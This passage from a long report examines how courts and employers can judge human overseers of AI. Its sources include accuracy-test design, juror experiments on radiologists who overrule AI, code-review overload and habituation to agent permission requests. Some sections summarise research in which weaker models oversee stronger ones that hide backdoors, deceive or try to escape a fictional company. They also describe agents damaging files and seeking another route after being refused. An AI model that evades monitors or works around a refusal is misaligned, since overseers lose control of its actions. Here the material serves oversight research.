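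A shorter test could focus on what has changed. If the new version fixes the scanning fault but misreads handwritten rent receipts, the office could plant misread receipts in the test and keep the earlier results for misapplied rules. But the office would need to know what the provider had changed, and even the provider may not know every new way the system fails.

### When there is no agreed right answer

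So far the test has had clear right answers, since a payslip shows either $1,600 or $1,900. Overseers may also have to notice unfairness, and people can disagree about which outputs are unfair. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory can be applied to unfair outputs too, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness.

Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system then invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men. The women's rate (30%) is only 75% of the men's (40%), so the result breaks the provider's rule. Under that rule, an overseer who flags the result has caught a fault, and one who lets it pass has missed it.

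The employer may still consider the selection fair, because with so few candidates, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the system had invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would be a very poor explanation for the gap, but the 80% rule gives the same result in both cases. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. They add that an overseer protecting candidates' rights would have to follow the law, not the provider's measure.

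If a court later found the selection lawful, the overseer who flagged it would have raised a false alarm and the one who passed it would have been right. The ruling could reverse their scores even though neither had done anything differently. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that in court proceedings, nothing outside the legal process can establish the correct outcome. A test for someone overseeing an AI system that advises judges may therefore have no independent answer key.

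Jakob and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the standard before they tested anyone. Their participants learned a rule for deciding, from three performance scores, which employees of a company deserved a pay rise. They then reviewed many decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged those that might involve gender discrimination. The panel had followed the rule in only some cases, so the researchers could count both catches and false alarms. Most earlier studies of how people recognise discrimination had used only a few cases and rarely included fair ones, which makes it impossible to tell whether someone is good at spotting discrimination or just quick to suspect it.

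In the first three of five studies, the harm a decision caused had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on response bias. Participants were more inclined to see discrimination when a decision had harmed someone. Benefits reviewers might similarly flag stopped payments more readily than overpayments. A test containing only stopped payments would then be a poor measure of how they handle other cases.

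The method can measure whether an overseer applies a given rule consistently, but not whether the rule is fair. A person who rejected a bad rule on principle would get a low score. So an employer can reasonably set a pass mark for applying a published fairness rule, but should not treat the score as proof that someone can recognise injustice.

### Has anyone tested AI overseers this way?

Ghanem has made one of the most specific proposals. His list of conditions for effective human review starts with competence, which he would track through each reviewer's "unaided catch rate on seeded faults, measured periodically". Reviewers would practise without the AI on a schedule, and the organisation would keep its test cases confidential and replace them regularly. He treats vigilance as a separate condition, which the organisation would check by following the catch rate on seeded faults over time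 and comparing how often reviewers override the system with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a system that is wrong 4% of the time is not really reviewing its recommendations.

The article is conceptual, reports no experiment and sets no pass mark. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, makes a related proposal to test, in every high-risk use, whether people can follow an algorithm's good advice and correct its bad advice. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes human oversight as the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI use in investigations that rely on publicly available information. Researchers in that field do not yet know when reviewers catch AI errors and when they merely approve them.

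At companies that develop AI, the small number of human reviews could limit a test of one person's ability to catch faults. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that staff review about 50 of them. At that rate, staff would need four weeks to review 200 transcripts with one seeded flaw each, even if they reviewed nothing else.

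The closest thing to a trial is a medical study by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In it, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Participants read that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. Their own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

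Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. Ghanem recommends this practice, but in the last block these participants' final answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, so on a measure like Ghanem's they would have seemed as competent at the end as at the beginning, even though they were abandoning many correct answers because the AI disagreed. This is a further reason to test reviewers with the AI's recommendation on the screen.

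Schlicker and colleagues compared groups, and ten recordings per block would be too few to grade individuals. A participant who got 6 out of 10 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The spread of the scores is still informative. If everyone had been equally able and each answer had been independent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the first block and 16 in the last. The actual standard deviations were 11 and 25. While the AI was mostly right, the participants were almost impossible to tell apart. When it failed completely, some resisted its wrong answers much better than others, though part of the difference came from the order in which they saw those answers. A hospital that tested them only on a system that was working well would have learned almost nothing about whom to rely on when it broke down.

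## What each standard does to incentives and blame

This report has so far assumed that the abilities of Reviewers A and B are fixed, but a legal standard can affect how able overseers become and how carefully they work. It gives them and their employers reasons to learn, to concentrate or to protect themselves from blame. These reasons can conflict, because a reviewer who fears a lawsuit may be safest accepting the machine's output.

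### Who has a reason to learn?

Economists have mostly treated skill as something that reduces the effort of taking care, as when a caseworker can check a file in 3 minutes instead of 5. *The reasonable person standard* (Endres and Friehe, 2014) models people who can invest in reducing this effort. It finds that a uniform standard may encourage this investment more than a standard tailored to how much effort care takes each person. Someone who learns to work faster keeps all the time saved under a uniform standard, whereas a tailored standard would then require more care from them.

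Skill can also make the same care more effective. In the model that Korsmo (2012) proposed in *Tailoring the Negligence Standard and a New Model of Injurer Skill*, a good driver causes fewer accidents than a bad driver who takes equal care. With this kind of skill, the standards have the opposite effects on learning. A uniform standard requires the same care from both drivers, and that care is no easier for the better one, so a driver gains nothing by learning. A tailored standard can reward the better driver by requiring less care. *Lost in Translation* (Korsmo, 2013) criticizes legal economists for concentrating almost entirely on the first kind of skill, although the two lead to sharply different prescriptions.

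Both effects appear in the figures that Ben-Shahar and Porat use to examine their "reasonable you" standard. The table shows what each improvement is worth before subtracting the cost of acquiring it:

| Improvement | Gain to society | Gain to the person, uniform standard | Gain to the person, tailored standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unskilled to skilled (care is cheaper) | $16 | $16 | –$4 |
| From risky to safe (care is more effective) | $10 if the standard is uniform, $12 if it is tailored | $0 | $20 |

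Under tailoring, an unskilled person who learned the skill would have to spend $13 on care instead of $9, and so would be worse off even if the lessons were free. A risky person, by contrast, might pay $15 for training that benefits society by only $12, because it cuts their own costs by $20. These figures assume that everyone meets the standard. An unskilled person might prefer to take too little care and compensate the victims, which would cost $21 on average instead of $24. Under a uniform standard, becoming skilled would then be worth $13 to that person, still exactly its worth to society.

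Korsmo later worked through an example in which even tailoring gives people too little reason to learn. Accidents would cost $100 on average if an unskilled person took no care. A skilled person causes a fifth of the losses of an unskilled person who takes the same care, but the skill costs $7 to acquire. Two formulas, reconstructed from his results, reproduce most of them closely. If *x* is the amount of care and *S* is 1 for an unskilled person and 0.2 for a skilled one, then

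expected accident losses = *S* × 100 × e^(−0.1*x*)

cost of care = e^(0.1*x*) − 1

For an unskilled person, the total is lowest at about 23 units of care, and for a skilled person at about 15. People who take the required care do not have to pay for the accidents that still happen, so they compare only their own costs:

| Person and standard | Units of care | Cost to the person, including any skill | Expected accident losses | Total |
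|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, tailored | 23 | $9 | $10 | $19 |
| Skilled, tailored | 15 | $10.50 | $4.50 | $15 |
| Skilled, tailored and then eased | 10.99 | $9 | $6.70 | $15.70 |

Staying unskilled costs the person $9 and becoming skilled costs $10.50, so nobody learns and society bears a cost of $19. A uniform standard does no better, since a skilled person would pay about $12.90 under it. Korsmo's solution, which he calls *over-tailoring*, is to ease the skilled person's standard further than safety alone would justify. If that standard is set slightly below 10.99 units of care, becoming skilled is just worthwhile, and the cost to society falls to about $15.70.

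### Which kind of skill does an overseer have?

Fault detection fits the second model better. B spends no longer on a file than A, but she catches 7 errors and he catches 4. Some reviewers are skilled because they read quickly, but under a fixed quota they mostly use the spare time to look at more of the file, which also raises their catch rate.

Unlike the skilled person in Korsmo's formula, who is five times safer even without taking any care, B catches nothing in a file she doesn't open. Her skill is therefore a reason to excuse her from extra checks, but never from the first one.

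An unread file costs a family $24 on average, and each reading costs the office $3. Suppose an ordinary colleague reads every file a second time and catches three-quarters of the remaining errors. Ignoring false alarms, the second reading saves $9 on each of A's files, $4.50 on each of an ordinary reviewer's and $2.25 on each of B's. It is therefore worth the $3 for A's files and the ordinary reviewer's, but not for B's. A sensible rule could require everyone to read every file once, and waive the second reading for reviewers who have shown that they catch nearly all errors.

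The waiver would save $600 a day on B's 200 files. The office would keep the money, because it pays for both the training and the reading time, while B earns the same salary however many people check her work. The driver in these economic models pays for lessons and also bears the burden of care, so the models apply more naturally to the office than to its reviewers. That is a reason to direct the incentive to train at the employer.

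Second readings also create a coordination problem, since each reader may rely on the other to be thorough. *Reasonableness* (Baker and Parameswaran 2023) models two people working towards the same goal, each of whom knows how burdensome effort is for themselves but not for the other. In the model, a planner who knew this about both people would still hold many people to a common standard, because it helps them coordinate and avoids wasted effort. The planner would lower the standard for the least able but never raise it for the most able. Ben-Shahar and Porat's hybrid raises the standard for some people and lowers it for nobody. The planner would therefore ask less of both A and B than the hybrid does, and the families on A's list might object to that.

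### Does answering for errors make people look harder?

A reviewer who has the skill may still need a reason to use it. Psychologists began testing this with pilots, who had to monitor increasingly automated cockpits. They distinguished two mistakes that automation bias can cause. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine without checking other evidence, or despite contrary evidence.

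In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This second finding came from a post hoc analysis, and it may show only that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

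Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had more success with imposed accountability. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, also reports that accountability improved performance in a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss. But much of the wider research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and Wilkins considers it unclear how well its findings apply to people working with machines.

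What people are held accountable for probably matters a great deal. Staff in the Robodebt scheme were accountable too, but for the number of notices they sent. Whether anyone will discover a mistake also matters. An experimenter knows which of the machine's suggestions were wrong, whereas a benefits office learns about a wrong approval only if somebody complains or rechecks the file. Threatening to discipline B for missed errors may therefore do little to make her more attentive if she expects nobody to find them. She would find it harder to ignore a log that shows her manager every file she left unopened.

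Neither kind of accountability would teach A to see a missing page, though it might make him flag more files.

### How jurors judge someone who overrules the AI

Juries in American malpractice trials often decide whether a doctor met the professional standard, and several experiments have examined how jurors react when AI was involved.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI system had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too.

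In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI. This rose to 73% when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had not, and was 50% when both had missed it. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), the difference between 50% and 56% was not statistically significant. The chest case showed the same pattern, with 79% siding with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality and about 64% or 65% in the other two conditions.

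So a radiologist gains no clear protection by agreeing with an AI's negative finding, but takes a considerable legal risk by disagreeing with a positive one. The easiest way to reduce that risk is to accept every positive finding. Some will be false and lead to unnecessary tests, but a patient is much less likely to sue over an extra scan than over a missed haemorrhage.

Hindsight may partly explain the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed in the 1990s that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to forgive a trained specialist for missing it. AI can point out the abnormality before the patient is harmed. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of AI's effects on the profession, notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could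 later find them.

Jurors were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the conditions where both the AI and the radiologist missed the abnormality, some participants learned the system's *false omission rate*, the share of its negative results that are wrong. The proportion siding with the patient fell from 50% to 34% in the brain case and fell to 56% in the chest case. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to imagine AI is always right. The accuracy figures that providers must declare under the AI Act could therefore become useful evidence for overseers.

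### Blame for accepting wrong advice and for rejecting right advice

In the radiology experiment, the AI and the doctor both answered a factual question. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined advice about treatment. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

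Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not on juries.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
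|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the larger dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give the larger dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The second figure for German physicians appears in print as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

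Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong in the two scenarios where the doctor accepted it, and right in the two where the doctor rejected it. Their participants therefore judged doctors who accepted wrong advice less harshly than doctors who rejected right advice. This result is discouraging for an overseer whose job is to stop faulty recommendations.

Among doctors who gave the same dose, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose they gave. Tobia and colleagues predicted that this incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. In the later American sample, however, agreement added only 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern survived, but an effect one-third as large might matter much less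 in a real trial.

The German physicians rated a doctor 0.76 points higher for using the larger dose on the AI's advice than for using it against that advice. For the standard dose, the difference was 0.24 points and not statistically significant. Having experts judge doctors' decisions may therefore not remove the pressure to follow AI, and may even increase it when the AI recommends something unusual.

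In all these studies, people judge a short written story in which harm has already occurred. Real jurors hear opposing experts, deliberate, and learn much more about what the doctor did. The studies also compare doctors who followed the AI's advice with doctors who rejected it, without specifying whether either could have noticed a fault in it. They show that an overseer has some reason to fear overruling a machine, but they cannot show how often this fear would change a decision.

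### A second look that reduces the blame

Employers may be able to reduce this fear by changing the workflow. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Half were told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the rest that the radiologist looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the first group, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the second.

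The second radiologist misread the scan twice, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors may reasonably have treated the first reading as a sign of diligence, because it meant the radiologist wasn't simply waiting to be told the answer. But the lower blame doesn't show that forming an opinion first prevents errors. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who gave their own answers first did worse than the others after the AI had failed completely.

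Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, that reading every scan twice would take longer but reduce legal liability. His co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that their study's results can help hospitals decide which workflow to require, whether to buy an AI product and when to settle a case. A hospital with an organisational duty would have good reason to use these results. It might then choose the workflow that looks best to a jury, so a regulator should ask for evidence that double reading also catches more haemorrhages.

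### Deferring and over-flagging

The pressures on a benefits reviewer can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *M* the cost of missing an error and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the file is the better choice when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a wrongly stopped payment costs $600 and a false alarm costs $20, as before, a reviewer should flag any recommendation with more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. But reviewers will also consider the consequences for themselves. Suppose each unnecessary override costs the reviewer the equivalent of $20, while a missed error carries a $600 penalty but only one in 50 is traced. The expected penalty for a miss is then $12, so it is in the reviewer's interest to flag only recommendations that are more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. The reviewer therefore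 defers to the AI, even though they may see its errors.

If every missed error comes to light and costs the reviewer $600, while a false alarm costs only $2 worth of irritation, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The reviewer will then hold up almost any file that looks slightly odd.

A common professional standard could push reviewers to defer to the AI or to refer too many files. If courts treat the AI's recommendation as a sign of what an ordinary reviewer would have concluded, overruling it becomes risky. If a prompt referral to a senior colleague always meets the standard, reviewers are safest referring a file whenever they have any doubt. Ten reviewers who each referred one file in ten would send 200 files a day to their seniors, who would need more than 16 hours to check them at 5 minutes each. The office would have to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed errors.

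An individual-ability standard reduces the pressure on A to flag files in self-defence, because he will not be blamed for errors he could not have seen. It also gives him a reason not to find out what he misses, since once he knows that he handles a certain kind of file badly, he must refer those files. Under full tailoring, if a high score on a test with seeded faults raises the level of care that a reviewer must show, a prudent candidate will miss a few faults on purpose. An entry condition gives anyone who wants the job a reason to score well, though a caseworker who would prefer other duties could fail deliberately.

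Under an organisational duty, the office sets the threshold. It will choose something close to the right one only if it pays for delays as well as missed errors. If it must compensate families for stopped payments but owes them nothing for delays, it will tell its reviewers to flag too much. If reviewers are accountable for nothing, the office loses whatever extra vigilance was found in the accountability experiments. It could keep most of that vigilance by holding reviewers accountable for opening the file and recording their reasons, which they control, and taking responsibility itself for the remaining errors.

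### Refusing the role

Some people may decide that the job isn't worth the risk of being held responsible for what a machine does, especially if they have followed the prosecution of the Uber safety driver or read about moral crumple zones.

The evidence on this is thin and mostly medical. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, which combined four studies, estimated that 38% of respondents worried about accountability for AI misdiagnoses, but the proportion ranged from 12% to 85% across the studies, so the average means little.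 One comparison suggests that people familiar with AI worry less. None of these figures measures how many doctors would turn the work down.

Personal liability could also drive away the reviewers an office most needs, especially if the law expects more of them because they are good. A doesn't know that he is a weak reviewer, so he has no particular reason to leave, whereas B probably has more job offers. Since her employer would normally pay the compensation, B may worry more about losing her job or her reputation than about a $600 bill. The office could promise her in writing that it will not hold an honest miss against her if she read the file properly.

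## What can be asked of an overseer when the AI is faster or better?

An employer that promises not to punish honest misses assumes that the overseer had a real chance to find the error. An AI system can remove that chance by producing more outputs than the overseer has time to check, or outputs the overseer could not judge even with unlimited time. A smaller quota or more staff would solve the first problem but not the second, so the employer needs to know which problem it has before deciding what to ask of its overseers.

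### Twice as many changes to review

Software companies met the volume problem early, because AI now writes much of their code and developers usually check one another's code before it goes into use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of *pull requests* completed per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product.

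Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
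| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to about 65. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The reviewers seem to have been as conscientious as before, but the company gave them more work than they could review carefully.

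He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss undiscovered defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer caught, or much of the earlier human review may have caught nothing. People who approve a change without comment may also have read it carefully.

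*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. It reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with far more automation, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

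Handing the review to AI may not solve the problem of volume either. Developers' answers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the claim that it does. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

### Approving what an agent does

To complete a task, an AI agent takes a series of actions, such as running commands or deleting files, and may ask for permission before each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests.

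That figure does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 3% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. But Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. Other evidence supports the results, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell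 in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

New users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has earned users' trust.

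Changing what users are asked to approve might help. The same users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, perhaps because a plan comes up less often and explains what the agent is trying to do. A single command can be impossible to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which even an alert user could not judge from the request as displayed.

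### When does an overseer reduce errors?

Suppose now that the overseer has enough time. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *h* the overseer's catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Assume that every flag reverses the output, so that flagging a wrong output makes it right and flagging a correct one makes it wrong. As a share of all outputs, the overseer then corrects *e* × *h* and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f*, which leaves a final error rate of

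*e* − *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Oversight therefore lowers the number of errors only when

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

An AI that gets 2% of 1,000 outputs wrong makes 20 errors. An overseer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct outputs would correct 10 of those errors but spoil about 29 of the 980 correct outputs, raising the number of errors from 20 to about 39. At that false-alarm rate, even an overseer who caught every error would make things worse, by correcting 20 outputs and spoiling about 29.

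This overseer is not guessing. A catch rate of 50% with 3% false alarms gives a *d′* of about 1.9, better than Reviewer A's. The difficulty is that errors are so rare that the overseer has nearly 50 chances to spoil a correct output for every chance to fix a wrong one. An improvement in the AI makes this worse:

| AI's error rate | Highest false-alarm rate at which someone who catches 75% of errors still helps |
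|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 4% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% |

So an overseer can go from useful to harmful without getting worse at the job. The overseer could respond by flagging fewer outputs. In the standard bell-curve model, the overseer with a *d′* of 1.9 does best by flagging only the most suspicious outputs, which catches about one error in eight and reduces the total number of errors from 20 to just under 19. Approving almost everything would then be rational, but would leave very little reason to employ an overseer.

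The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. The overseer in the example is still worth having if missing an error does more than about three times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, and at the benefits office a missed error does 30 times as much. Flags also do not always reverse the output. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent refused permission may look for another way to do the same thing, so even a correct refusal may prevent nothing.

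### A second opinion on each flag

A false alarm costs the benefits office only $20 because somebody checks the file again before the decision changes. A second check can also make the overseer in the example useful. Suppose a second reviewer, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, decides whether to reverse each flagged output. The first reviewer flags about 39 outputs, of which 10 are wrong and 29 correct. If the two reviewers' judgments are independent, the second reverses 5 of the wrong outputs and only about 1 of the correct ones. Reading those 39 outputs twice reduces the total from 20 errors to about 16.

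The result depends on requiring both reviewers to agree. If either could reverse an output alone, as when either of two people can block a biometric match, they would together catch 15 of the 20 errors but also reverse about 58 correct outputs, leaving about 63 errors in total.

The two reviewers' errors are probably not independent, because a correct output that looked odd to the first reviewer will probably look odd to the second. If the second reviewer upheld more than about 17% of the first one's false alarms, the two would again do worse than the AI alone. An employer should therefore give the second reviewer evidence that the first did not have, such as the claimant's explanation.

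### Do people and AI do better together?

Experimental results are broadly consistent with the arithmetic. *When Combinations of Humans and AI are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a review of earlier experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The losses occurred when the AI was the better of the two, while combining them tended to improve results when the person was better. Gaube and colleagues cite the review among the evidence that oversight can fail. Its finding is an average over many tasks, and most of the participants were users of AI advice, not trained overseers.

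*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes a later study from the Max Planck Society, in which Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined people and AI were more accurate still, because the two made different mistakes. The study pooled separate diagnoses, whereas an overseer usually sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. Its result is therefore a reason to collect a human judgment independently, but it does not show that asking a person to approve the AI's answer would work as well.

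In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked nearly all the dangerous commands that the human testers refused. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that it had allowed, so both together would have stopped 943 (89.6%). If the testers had caught the 116 commands it missed at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 17 of them rather than 6, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check, so we can't tell whether adding a person would do more good than harm.

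### When the overseer is much weaker than the system

No experiment can yet show how people would oversee systems far more capable than themselves, so researchers have used weaker AI models in place of people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes four games in which weaker models oversee stronger ones. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

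They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player rated *E*<sub>G</sub> should beat an opponent rated *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

A player's chance of winning is 50% against an opponent with the same rating and about 9% against one rated 400 points higher. The same gap in general ability can produce different gaps in different games, so Engels and colleagues estimated how much general ability helps each role. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did hardly any better than less capable ones. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers.

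They then calculated the chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The chances of successful oversight generally fall further as the gap between overseer and AI widens. These figures already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Nesting often helps, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

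These percentages are extrapolated from simple games between models such as GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to deceive. A benefits system isn't designed to deceive its reviewer, so they are weak evidence about A or B. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that the choice of task can matter as much as the choice of overseer. A reviewer far less able than the AI can still check an income figure against a payslip, but more time wouldn't give any reviewer the evidence needed to check a prediction that a family will commit fraud next year.

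### Must a professional defer to a better system?

If a system is more accurate than most doctors, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong may face a claim for not deferring. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in certain fields. The argument is that reasonable care means taking precautions whose benefits justify the burden, and following the more accurate system prevents harm with almost no effort.

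Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, disagrees. She argues that a system's better average performance does not settle what is reasonable for a doctor, because that depends on what a person in the doctor's position could understand and act on. She says a doctor cannot easily tell how often the system will be wrong for his or her own patients, who may differ from those in the test data. She also argues that the system should be compared with that particular doctor, since a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a very good one. And a system can improve the average while doing worse for patients with rare conditions or from minorities, so a rule of deference could sacrifice those patients for the benefit of the majority.

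Berz accepts that a duty can arise, but only if the system has regulatory approval, suits the patient, and has been endorsed by a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made its recommendation. A doctor who then departs from the recommendation has to give a reason, such as evidence that the system performs badly for patients like this one; unease alone is not enough. Following the system blindly can also be negligent, for instance if its answer contradicts the laboratory results.

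Several of these steps are open to challenge. The point about the particular doctor is hard to reconcile with the objective standard, which Berz praises because it spares courts from fitting duties to individuals. The point also helps a doctor with B's ability more than one with A's. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, an earlier statement of her argument, calls comparing a system with each clinician "a daunting task". It is daunting for one doctor, but a hospital could do much of the work with test cases. Supporters of deference could add that a doctor's own error rate for an unusual patient is just as uncertain as the machine's. They might also ask why the doctor must understand the recommendation if good trials show that following it saves lives, since doctors prescribe drugs based on trials. Berz replies that AI testing does not yet offer the assurance that drug trials do,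 which is a good argument now but would weaken as testing improved.

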